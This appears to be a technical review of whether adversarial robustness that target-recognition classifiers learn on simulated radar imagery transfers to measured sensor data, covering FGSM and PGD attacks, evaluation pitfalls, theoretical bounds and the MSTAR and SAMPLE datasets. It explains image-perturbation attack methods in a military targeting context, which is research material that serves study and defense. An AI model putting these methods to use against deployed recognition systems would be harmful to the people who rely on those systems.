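# Does adversarial robustness learned on simulated imagery hold on measured sensor data?

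## Adversarial training, simulated images and how to compare the two losses

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. The standard way to obtain it is adversarial training, which alters the training images to cause errors as the model learns. Researchers developed both ideas on photographs and handwritten digits, where real examples are plentiful. Real images of military vehicles are scarce, so developers often train on images simulated from 3D models. It is an open question whether robustness learned on simulated images holds on images from a sensor.

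Much of the relevant work concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image by combining the echoes that a moving antenna receives along its path. SAR works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides automatic target recognition into detection, which finds candidate objects in a large scene, and classification, which names them. The question here is about classification. The paper uses "robustness" to cover changes of pose, speckle noise, occlusion and jamming as well as deliberate perturbation. Here the word means only resistance to deliberate perturbation, which a model can lack even when it is highly robust in the other ways.

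Real radar images are scarce because a vehicle's radar signature changes with the viewing angle, the sensor's frequency and bandwidth, the ground under the vehicle, the position of its turret and doors, and whether a fuel tank has been removed. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, judge it infeasible to measure enough of these combinations and regard simulation as the only practical substitute.

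### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximize a network's error, could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different subset of the data, misclassify it, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

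*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a definition of adversarial examples that later work shares. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an image z is an adversarial example for x when z is a valid image, the classifier gives it a different label, and its distance from x is at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is meaningful only once the distance is specified. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each pixel separately. Under the ℓ2 norm, it limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change in a few pixels.

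In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why tiny changes to an image can matter. Suppose a unit in the network computes w·x, a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect on the sum grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the sum rises by 10,000εm.

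Random noise of the same size mostly cancels in that sum. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with random noise as large as the attack, and the attack still caused errors on 86 to 90 percent of the images. Simulators routinely add sensor noise, which may help a model cope with a noisy sensor, but this result gives little reason to expect that noise to stop an attacker.

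The budget must also be small enough that the original label still applies. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

### The training objective and two ways to attack

The usual formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

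minimize over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, δ is the change to the image and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model on the images the attack produces. If the training data are simulated images, training minimizes the worst-case loss around those images, and the loss on measured images is not part of the objective.

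Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practice relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and then takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 120 becomes 128 if brightening it raises the loss and 112 if darkening it does. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest or most damaging change.

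Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image that differs from the original by no more than 8 levels in any pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
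3. Move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has gone more than 8 levels from its original value or has left the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2 until seven steps are complete.

In training, the model then updates its weights on the resulting image. In testing, the evaluator checks whether the label is still right.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network reached 95.2 percent on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training but 87.3 percent with PGD training. Small networks did far worse, and some assigned every image to one fixed class. Networks trained only on FGSM images at a large ε learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD.

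Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on unaltered images, which causes confusion in the radar literature. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM training cut a network's error on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent. In a larger network of the same kind, it cut the error under FGSM attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. These results concern different quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated budget. A study can use adversarial training to improve clean accuracy without ever measuring robust accuracy.

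Unlike an attack on a photograph, a radar attack can act at different points in the processing chain. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, applied FGSM to the received signal before the software formed an image from it, reasoning that a real adversary can change echoes but not pixels. Their data were simulated radar images of cylinders, cones and similar shapes. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 89.6 to 87.1 percent and raised their robustness index from 0.0201 to 0.0213, a gain about the same size as the ±0.0011 reported for each index value. The index is the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, relative to the size of the image, so it cannot stand in for robust accuracy at a fixed ε. Because every test image was simulated, the experiment does not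 show whether robustness transfers to measured sensor data.

### Robust accuracy is relative to an attack

When an attack on an image fails, some other change within the same budget may still succeed. Any reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the true worst-case accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a higher number.

Stronger attacks lower the measured accuracy of even a sound defense. With ε fixed at 8, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1 percent under FGSM, 50.0 under seven-step PGD and 45.8 under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from the same work to 44.0 percent. The model and the budget hardly change across these results, so the drop comes from the attacker's greater effort.

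The gap can be large when a defense is unsound. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions, a method that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 published models with deterministic defenses and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, including 13 where it was more than 10 points lower. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9 percent to 26.9 percent.

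A common reason for such failures is gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as hiding the gradients without removing the vulnerability. Croce and Hein give the example of an extremely confident network. The gradient of its loss rounds to zero on a computer, so PGD has no direction in which to move. Dividing all the network's output scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of its decisions, and the attack starts to work.

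A weak attack may not even rank models correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image encoders with 10-step and then 200-step PGD at the same ε. One encoder kept 60.1 percent of its correct answers under the shorter attack and 8.4 percent under the longer one, while another lost only 2 points. The share of correct answers that survived ten steps had essentially no rank correlation with the further loss at 200 steps (−0.006). Results can also depend on which software library runs the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they come to the best result that any tested attack achieves, and the same attack scored 90.9 percent in one library and 26 percent in another.

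Weak attacks perform unevenly across models, so there is no good reason to assume that they overstate robustness equally on simulated and measured images and that the error cancels when the two are compared. If ten PGD steps are nearly enough on simulated images but far from enough on measured ones, the loss of robustness will look smaller than it is.

The same budget ε represents the same physical change in both sets of images only if they are scaled the same way. Goodwin and colleagues fed their network the logarithm of the echo strength, in decibels, shifted and divided by 50. On that scale, a pixel change of 0.02 is one decibel, or roughly 12 percent in amplitude, whether the pixel is a bright glint or dim ground. On a linear scale, the same ε would barely change the glint but could be larger than the ground's own pixel value.

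### From a 3D model to an image

Simulated imagery, which radar papers usually call synthetic, is the output of a calculation that starts from a 3D model and a model of the sensor. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SynSAR*, describe a current radar simulator in enough detail to follow. It begins with a 3D scene whose surfaces carry physical properties such as roughness, soil moisture and type of pavement. A ray tracer sends out rays from the direction of the radar and follows each through up to five bounces. For each return the program works out the strength and the position in the image. The final image is a sum:

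s(r) = Σ Aₙ h(r − rₙ) + Σ aₘ h(r − rₘ) + w(r)

The Aₙ are echoes from structures large enough to trace one by one, such as walls and corners. They have a phase, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. The aₘ are echoes from rough surfaces and foliage, which vary on the scale of the wavelength, about 3 centimeters for this kind of radar. That is too fine to model as geometry, so the program draws the aₘ at random with the right average power. This randomness produces speckle, the grain of radar images. The function h is the sensor's response to a single point, and w is thermal noise.

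Position in such an image depends on distance from the antenna, so the image can look odd to anyone used to photographs. For example, at an incidence angle of 35 degrees, a roof 30 meters high appears about 43 meters from the building's footprint.

Simulators for vehicles work on the same principles with a smaller scene. Camus and colleagues compare two of them. MOCEM, developed over two decades for the French defense ministry, searches the 3D model for the plates and corners that dominate a radar signature and computes each one's contribution from a formula. Salsa traces rays and sums their contributions, which reproduces these effects without modeling each one separately. Both first produce an ideal, noise-free image, then apply the chosen radar's transfer function, which sets the resolution, side lobes and noise level. Programs that solve the full equations of electromagnetism are more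 faithful but too slow for generating training sets.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for the faster kind of simulator. A MOCEM training set took two weeks to generate on two personal computers in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022). Salsa produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, according to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026).

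For visible light, a renderer traces sunlight and skylight as they reflect off textured surfaces into a simulated camera. The same 3D scene can be used for both radar and optical images, and Song and colleagues render a matching optical image for each of their radar images. Infrared needs an extra stage because warm surfaces emit the radiation that the sensor records. The program has to estimate the temperature of each surface from sun, air, wind and engine heat, convert temperature and emissivity into radiation, and then account for the atmosphere and the detector. The same tank can therefore look quite different in infrared just after its engine has stopped than it does at dawn.

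Unlike simulated imagery, generated imagery comes from a trained generative model, such as a diffusion model. Song and colleagues point out that such models usually work without the 3D scene or the viewing geometry, and that they are trained on real radar images.

### Where simulated and measured images differ

The 2022 MOCEM study distinguishes three levels of developer knowledge. The sensor is known, so it should be simulated accurately. The vehicle is partly known. Its surroundings are unknown, so imitating any particular background would be pointless.

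Most of the trouble lies with the vehicle. The usual reference for measured radar images is MSTAR, a public collection with ten classes of military vehicle seen from the air. Developers who simulate those classes often take 3D models from the internet, and *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) notes that the turret, gun or outside equipment of such a model may differ from those of the vehicle the radar measured. MSTAR contains three variants each of two vehicles, which differ in details such as side skirts. The makers of SAMPLE, a public set of paired simulated and measured images, used detailed records of the actual vehicles to make the simulated images closely match the measured ones. Camus and colleagues consider this much more favorable than anything an operational user could expect.

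Camus and colleagues compared simulated and measured images of one infantry fighting vehicle. The ground clutter, sensor response and thermal noise matched well, and a viewer would have struggled to tell the images apart without labels. The remaining differences were in the vehicle's signature, which is what a recognizer is supposed to use. To account for differences between simulated and measured images, the group randomly varies the resolution, background, noise and target position for every training image, a practice called domain randomization.

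A simulator's agreement with physics does not establish how well a network trained on its images will transfer to measured data. Song and colleagues checked their simulator against exact formulas and found a median error of 5 centimeters in the extent of shadows and displaced structures. Networks trained only on its images outperformed networks trained on real pairs at aligning radar with optical images, but did worse than networks trained on real images at mapping land cover. Both tests measured performance without an attack.

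Mismatch can also reduce robustness without changing clean accuracy. A measured image may lie nearer to a decision boundary than its simulated counterpart and still be classified correctly, but a smaller perturbation is then enough to cause a misclassification.

### Four numbers and three yardsticks

To test whether robustness carries over to measured data, and whether it falls more than clean accuracy does, we need a single model's clean and robust accuracy on both simulated and measured test images, with the same attack and budget on both. The clean drop is the fall in clean accuracy from the simulated to the measured test set, and the robust drop is the same fall in robust accuracy. Retention is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy on the same images, which is the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. Huang and colleagues define nearly the same quantity, but they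 track only the rival class that was closest before the attack.

Even with all four numbers in hand, the verdict depends on the yardstick. The figures in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Simulated test images | Measured test images | Fall in points | Fall in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 70% | 25 | 26% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% | 20 | 33% |
| Retention | 63% | 57% | 6 | 10% |

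Clean accuracy fell further in percentage points, but robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion. Retention falls exactly when robust accuracy loses a larger fraction of itself than clean accuracy does, so it always gives the same result as the proportional comparison.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy separates two causes of the loss. If retention had stayed at 63 percent, robust accuracy on the measured images would have been about 44 percent (63 percent of 70), but it was 40. So about 16 of the 20 points were lost because the model recognizes fewer measured vehicles, and about 4 because it resists attacks less well on the vehicles it does recognize. An engineer would address the 16 points with better simulation, but the other 4 would need a different remedy.

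Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged, and any image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. If clean accuracy on measured images falls to 30 percent, robust accuracy is at most 30 percent, however good the adversarial training was. We may then learn nothing about robustness itself from a large drop in robust accuracy. A small drop can also mislead if the model had almost no robustness to lose. A network with 2 percent robust accuracy on simulated images can drop by at most 2 points, so subtracting the two accuracies would make its robustness seem to transfer very well.

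Retention can also mislead unless it is reported with clean accuracy. The small networks that gave every image the same label keep that label under any attack, so their retention is 100 percent even though they are useless as classifiers. Cinà and colleagues make a related point about curves that plot robust accuracy against ε. These curves depend on the model's clean accuracy, so they don't allow a fair comparison between models whose clean accuracy differs.

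Small test sets make these comparisons less certain. The measured half of the SAMPLE test split that Camus and colleagues describe has 539 images. With that many images, sampling error alone is about 4 points either way for a robust accuracy near 40 percent, and about 5 points for retention in the invented example. The example's fall in retention from 63 to 57 percent would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance.

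## What theory says about robustness when the data change

When a classifier moves from simulated to measured images, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy can fall by different amounts. Theorists have proved limits on both drops, but because these limits hold for any classifier, they are too loose to predict much about a particular vehicle recognizer. A simple model with explicit numbers is more informative. In it, either accuracy can fall further than the other.

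### Distance between two sets of images

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) gives a theorem on when robustness learned on substitute data carries over to real data. The paper used generated images as the substitute, but the theorem assumes nothing about where the images come from, so it also applies to images from a radar simulator. Below, S is the distribution of simulated images and T is the distribution of measured ones.

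The theorem treats robustness as a distance. For a classifier h and a distribution D of labeled images, average robustness is

Rob(h, D) = E₍x,y₎ [ inf of d(x′, x) over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

where d(x′, x) is the distance between two images. In words, find the nearest image to x that the classifier gets wrong, note how far away it is, and average over the data. An image that the classifier already misclassifies contributes zero.

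The other quantity is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Take all the simulated and all the measured images of one class and match them up in pairs. The cost of a matching is the average distance between partners, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost that any matching can reach. Sehwag and colleagues compute it within each class and then average over the classes:

cwd(S, T) = E_y [ inf over J of E₍x,x″₎∼J d(x, x″) ]

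Here J stands for a way of matching the images of class y in S with the images of class y in T. (Formally it is a joint distribution whose two marginals are those two sets, so one image can have several partners, each with a share of its weight.) If every class is equally common in S and T, then for any classifier

|Rob(h, S) − Rob(h, T)| ≤ cwd(S, T)

The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality. Under the best matching, each simulated image has a measured partner with the same label. For one such pair, let x′ be the image nearest to the measured one that the classifier gets wrong. Because the partners share a label, x′ is also an error for the simulated image. The distance from the simulated image to its nearest error is therefore at most the distance to its partner plus the distance from the partner to x′. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on simulated images exceeds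 robustness on measured images by at most the Wasserstein distance. The theorem also allows a model to be more robust on measured images, and exchanging the two sets in the argument gives the same limit on that difference.

Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance between two real image distributions, so Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They drew ten classes from 128-dimensional Gaussian distributions, robustly trained a four-layer network on them, and then repeatedly shifted the distributions by changing each class's mean and covariance. The change in average robustness stayed below the limit each time. They used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which has a closed formula for Gaussians and is never smaller than the distance in the theorem. The check therefore illustrates a result that was already proved and doesn't show how tight the limit is for images.

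In the worst case, the loss of robustness equals the limit. For any classifier and any distribution, Sehwag and colleagues construct a second distribution by moving every image part of the way toward its nearest misclassified input, which lowers average robustness by the full distance moved. That shift is itself an attack, whereas a simulator's errors have no particular reason to point toward the decision boundary, so we expect them to reduce robustness less per unit of distance. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method can guarantee a smaller loss on average.

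A related result covers training sets that mix simulated and measured images. If a fraction p of the mixture is measured, the limit on the difference between the mixture and purely measured data is (1 − p) times the Wasserstein distance between simulated and measured data. Replacing 5 percent of a simulated training set with measured images would therefore lower the limit by 5 percent.

### Average robustness is not robust accuracy

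Average robustness cannot substitute for robust accuracy at a fixed ε, and neither can the index that Goodwin and colleagues reported for their simulated shapes. Suppose that the nearest error is 1.01 units from every simulated image and 0.99 units from every measured image. Average robustness falls by only 0.02 from the simulated to the measured images, but robust accuracy at ε = 1 falls from 100 percent to zero.

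The matching argument does yield a statement about robust accuracy if we are willing to give something up. Pick an allowance t. If a simulated image keeps its correct label under every change up to ε + t, and its measured partner lies within t of it, then the partner keeps its label under every change up to ε. Hence:

robust accuracy on T at ε ≥ robust accuracy on S at (ε + t) − share of pairs more than t apart

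Setting ε to zero turns the left side into clean accuracy on measured images. Robustness on simulated images can therefore improve clean accuracy on measured ones, which gives radar groups a good reason to use adversarial training even when they have no attacker in mind. But any robustness needed to cover the gap between simulated and measured images is not available against an attacker. If a model resists changes up to 0.06 on simulated images and needs 0.05 of that to cover the gap, its guarantee against an attacker extends only to changes up to 0.01. Clean accuracy could then hold up well while robust accuracy collapsed.

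### How close would simulated and measured pairs have to be?

SAMPLE, the radar collection of paired simulated and measured images, can be used to estimate an upper limit on the distance in the theorem. DSIAC's *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, from a US Defense Department information center, uses "synthetic/measurement gap" for the difference that remains when target and imaging parameters are the same. Each pair shows one vehicle from one viewing angle, so the pairing is a valid matching within each class, though another matching might have a smaller average distance. The average distance between partners is therefore an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and measured halves. If that average were smaller than a model's average robustness on the simulated half, the theorem would guarantee some robustness on the measured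 half.

Nobody seems to have published the average distance between the paired synthetic and measured images in SAMPLE. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, show the pairs with the lowest and highest root mean squared error among the dataset's 1,345, but don't give the values. To fall within the attack limit they usually use, the distance would have to be at most 16/255, or about 0.063, per pixel, on images cropped to 64 by 64 pixels and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

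Under the ℓ∞ norm, the average distance between paired images would be below the usual budget only if the two images in a pair typically differed by less than 16 gray levels out of 255 at every one of their 4,096 pixels. A bright glint displaced by one pixel is enough to exceed that limit.

An ℓ2 budget allows larger differences in single pixels but is no less strict overall. Sehwag and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 127/255, about 0.5, for small photographs with 3,072 values each, close to the 4,096 in a 64 by 64 image. For an image of that size, the ℓ2 distance is 64 times the root mean squared difference per pixel. Paired images 0.5 apart would therefore differ by about 0.008 per pixel, or two gray levels. Even if a model's average robustness were twice that budget, the pairs would need to agree to within four gray levels.

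Real pairs are very unlikely to be that close. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulated half of SAMPLE models the ground as a uniform random rough surface, so it differs visibly from the measured half in how strong the speckle is and how brightly the ground reflects. Even if the speckle statistics were perfect, the images would still differ, because the simulator's random pattern cannot match the one the radar recorded.

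The pair distance exaggerates the harm that speckle does. Suppose the partners differ only by independent random noise of size s in each pixel, so that their ℓ2 distance is about 64s. A linear classifier responds only to the part of the difference that lies along its weights, and that part has a typical size of only s because the noise in different pixels mostly cancels. The pair distance then overstates the movement toward or away from the boundary by a factor of about 64. The same cancellation made random noise much weaker than an attack in the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues.

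Pairing each measured image with a simulated one with similar speckle might reduce the average distance between pairs, but only slightly in a finite collection. Sehwag and colleagues report that, for seven generative models, the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real photograph is between 9.0 and 10.1. If those are ℓ2 distances on the 0-to-1 scale, they are 18 to 20 times the budget, and no matching of those samples could have a smaller average distance. Yet the models differed widely in how much robustness transferred from their images to real photographs. In thousands of dimensions, even two samples of images from the same source are always far apart, so a large measured distance is weak evidence of a large difference between the distributions.

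The theorem is true but doesn't help answer this question, because it is consistent with a robust model losing all of its robustness on measured radar images or none of it.

### Bounds from domain adaptation

An older line of theory avoids pixel distances and asks instead whether classifiers can notice the difference between two domains. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, restate its best-known result, which Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. Let L(h, D) be the share of images from D that a two-class classifier h gets wrong, and let H be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all networks of a certain design. Then for every h in H

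L(h, T) ≤ L(h, S) + ½ div(S, T) + γ(S, T)

Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of simulated images and some fraction of measured images. The divergence, div, is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers in H. The last term, γ, is the smallest value that a single classifier in H can achieve for the sum of its errors on simulated and measured images.

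To see why these terms suffice, let h* be that best joint classifier. On measured images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on measured images exceeds that on simulated images by at most half the divergence. On simulated images, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these contributions gives the bound.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to the adversarial loss L_adv, which counts an image as an error if any change within the attacker's budget causes one. Up to a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow,

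L_adv(h, T) ≤ L(h, S) + max over T̃ of [ div(S, T̃) + 2γ(S, T̃) ]

where S and T now stand for finite samples, and T̃ is any version of the measured sample that an attacker could make by changing each image within the budget.

The maximum appears because an attack is, in effect, a further change of domain. For a fixed classifier, the worst attack replaces each measured image with the altered version that raises the classifier's error most. The classifier's ordinary error on this altered sample equals its adversarial error on the original one, so a bound of the older kind applies, with the altered sample as the target. But the altered sample depends on the classifier, and the theorem has to cover every classifier in H, so it takes the maximum over all possible altered samples.

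Both terms can grow under this maximum. An attacker can raise the divergence by pushing measured images further from anything the simulator produces. An attacker can also push a measured image of one vehicle toward the simulated images of another. This can raise the joint error, because a single classifier may be unable to label both correctly. Wang and colleagues note that practitioners of ordinary domain adaptation usually assume the joint error is small and ignore it, and that this assumption is less safe here. With radar, the joint error could be substantial even before an attack, for example if a 3D model has the wrong turret.

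The adversarial bound can never be smaller than the ordinary one, because the attacker may leave every image alone, which makes the unaltered measured sample one of the candidates for T̃. But a larger upper bound on the loss does not imply a larger loss, so the two bounds do not predict that robust accuracy will fall further than ordinary accuracy. The adversarial bound also starts from the ordinary error on simulated images, so the bracketed part must account for the attack's whole effect, including the damage it would do if the simulator were perfect. The formula has no term for the robust drop, which is the difference between two adversarial results.

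The divergence also makes both bounds weak for modern networks. If H contains a classifier that gives every image the same label and a network that tells simulated from measured images with accuracy a, the divergence is at least 2(2a − 1). Such networks are easy to train. In work by Sehwag and colleagues, an 18-layer network distinguished generated from real photographs with at least 98.3 percent accuracy for all seven generative models. At 98.3 percent accuracy, the divergence is at least 1.93 out of a possible 2. The older bound then allows a target error of 97 percent even if its other terms are zero, whereas coin-tossing gives an error of 50 percent. The adversarial bound lacks the factor of one half, so it reaches 100 percent when a is 75 percent.

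These results have been more useful for designing training methods than for guaranteeing robustness. The divergence can be far smaller when computed on a network's internal features than on raw images, and a training method can reduce it if unlabeled measured images are available. Wang and colleagues built such a method from their bound. Source-only training uses no measured images, so nothing in its objective acts on the divergence.

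### A linear classifier with numbers

Bounds cannot determine whether clean or robust accuracy falls further, but an explicit model can show what is possible. For a linear classifier with two classes, an image's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The best attack within an ℓ∞ budget lowers every margin by the same amount, as in the weighted sum of Goodfellow and colleagues. If the margins of simulated images follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, clean accuracy is the share of the curve above zero, which is 97.7 percent. If the attack subtracts 1 from each margin, robust accuracy is the share of the original curve above 1, which is 84.1 percent.

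Now let measured images differ in one of four ways:

| Change on measured images | Attack subtracts | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin falls by 0.5 | 1 | 97.7% → 93.3% | 84.1% → 69.1% | 86% → 74% |
| Mean margin falls by 3 | 2 | 97.7% → 15.9% | 50.0% → 0.1% | 51% → 1% |
| Spread of margins doubles | 2 | 97.7% → 84.1% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 51% → 59% |
| Attack becomes more effective | 1, then 1.5 | 97.7% → 97.7% | 84.1% → 69.1% | 86% → 71% |

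In the first row, clean accuracy falls by 4 points and robust accuracy by 15. Without an attack, the classifier newly misclassifies the images whose margins were between 0 and 0.5 before the shift. Under attack, it newly misclassifies those whose margins were between 1 and 1.5, where the bell curve is much higher. In the second row, clean accuracy falls by 82 points, more than the 50-point fall in robust accuracy. Without an attack, the larger shift causes the classifier to misclassify every image with a margin between 0 and 3, a range that includes the peak of the curve. Under attack, it already misclassified half the images before the shift.

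When the shift only lowers the mean, robust accuracy loses more points than clean accuracy exactly when the attack and the shift together subtract less than twice the original mean margin. That threshold is 4 in both rows, and the attack and shift subtract 1.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Any recognizer that is more than 50 percent accurate under attack on simulated images and without attack on measured ones meets this condition. The second row is a valid counterexample, but nobody would field such a system, because 15.9 percent accuracy is worse than guessing between two classes.

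The case in the third row is harder to rule out. Measured images may be more varied than simulated ones, with some vehicles easier to recognize than in simulation and others harder. Clean accuracy then falls by nearly 14 points but remains useful. Robust accuracy stays the same because the attack had already moved the middle of the curve to zero, and widening the curve does not move its middle.

The proportional measure doesn't give a law either. If margins follow a bell curve and a shift only lowers their mean, retention always falls, whatever the size of the attack. In the third row, though, retention rises. Actual margins may not follow a bell curve, and the network may not be linear.

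The fourth row describes a risk specific to adversarial training. This training makes the network's output change slowly around simulated images. The output may change faster around measured images, which the network never trained on, and the same perturbation budget would then reduce the margin more. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so the row only imitates what a deep network might do.

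The first row also illustrates the theorem of Sehwag and colleagues. If the weights are scaled so that one unit of distance changes the margin by at most one unit, and each measured image lies 0.5 closer to the boundary than its simulated partner, the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Average robustness falls from 2.01 to 1.53, a loss of 0.48, which is just under the theorem's limit of 0.5. The same loss in average robustness accompanies a fall in robust accuracy of 4, 15 or 19 points, depending on whether the attack subtracts 0, 1 or 2.

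### Are robust features the ones a simulator gets right?

A more hopeful argument is that adversarial training on simulated images steers the network toward features that measured images share. Some patterns that help to tell classes apart are so faint that a small change to the image can erase or reverse them. Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on these, so it relies instead on patterns too strong for the allowed perturbations to undo, such as the arrangement of a vehicle's brightest reflections or the outline of its shadow. These follow from the vehicle's geometry, so the simulator can compute them from the 3D model, whereas it can only imitate speckle and ground texture. If this is right, both clean accuracy and robustness should transfer better than they would from ordinary training.

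The argument requires the simulator's errors to be small compared with the perturbation budget. The literal version, in which every measured image lies within the budget of its simulated partner, fails because realistic pairs are too far apart. A weaker version, which requires only the errors that affect the network's features to be small, can still hold. That is a reasonable hope, but a feature can resist small pixel changes without agreeing between simulator and sensor, and vice versa.

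Sehwag and colleagues trained networks to tell generated photographs from real ones while an attacker altered the images to fool the networks. If such a network still succeeds against changes of size up to ε, it must be using some difference between the two sources that those changes cannot hide. In radar, for example, if simulated ground had an average brightness of 0.20 and measured ground 0.35, a network could set its threshold at 0.275 and still be right after an attacker moved every pixel by 0.063.

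To summarize how visible a difference is, Sehwag and colleagues plot the accuracy of the best such network against ε and take the area between that curve and the 50 percent expected from guessing. They prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times this area. Their estimates ranged from 0.06 for one diffusion model to 1.55 for the worst of the seven generative models, so images from some models had robust features that revealed their origin, while images from others had hardly any.

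A mark that appears on every simulated image would by itself mislead a vehicle classifier only if its strength varied with the class, because otherwise it would not help to tell one vehicle from another. Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *A Frequency-Coupled Latent Space Facilitates Synthetic-to-Measured SAR Image Translation*, found something like this in SAMPLE. They compared the spatial frequencies in the paired images, without attacking any classifier, and found that the simulated ones had too much power in coarse patterns. The excess peaked at a factor of 2.2, for patterns that repeat about every 29 pixels. All ten vehicles showed it, from about 2 decibels for the worst-reproduced vehicles down to 0.8 for the ZSU-23, an anti-aircraft gun.

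The simulated vehicles therefore differ from one another in coarse brightness in ways that the measured vehicles do not. Liao and colleagues note that these low frequencies hold most of the energy in the scene and much of what distinguishes the targets, so a network is likely to use them. It is unclear whether the simulation errors are big enough to count as robust at a budget of 16/255, because a ratio of power does not translate directly into a difference in pixel values.

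Errors in the 3D model are a clearer example. If the simulated tank has its gun or an equipment box in the wrong place, every simulated image from a given angle will show a bright reflection in the same wrong place. The network can learn to identify the tank by that reflection, and a small perturbation cannot remove it. Robust accuracy would be excellent on simulated test images, which contain the same reflection, but the measured vehicle would not produce it.

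The two arguments lead to opposite predictions about the effect of a larger training budget ε. If most of the simulator's errors are faint, raising ε should stop the network from using them and improve transfer, until ε is large enough to destroy useful features too. If the worst errors are strong and tied to the class, raising ε removes faint features first, including those that simulated and measured images share, and makes the network rely more on errors such as the misplaced gun.

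## Training on synthetic radar images and testing on their measured counterparts

SAMPLE should be the easiest radar test for robustness learned on simulated images, because its makers removed most of the differences between the simulated and measured vehicles. Many groups have trained recognizers on its simulated half and tested them on its measured half, some with adversarial training. Almost all of this work measured clean accuracy.

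### The MSTAR measurements

SAMPLE's measured images come from the program that produced the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defense research agency DARPA collected the data in the 1990s with an airborne radar whose wavelength is about 3 centimeters. Each vehicle image is 128 by 128 pixels, with one vehicle near the center. The resolution is 0.3 meters, so a tank 7 meters long spans about 23 resolution cells. MSTAR has more than 8,000 vehicle images, taken from nearly every direction and at several elevation angles, and 100 larger images of terrain without vehicles.

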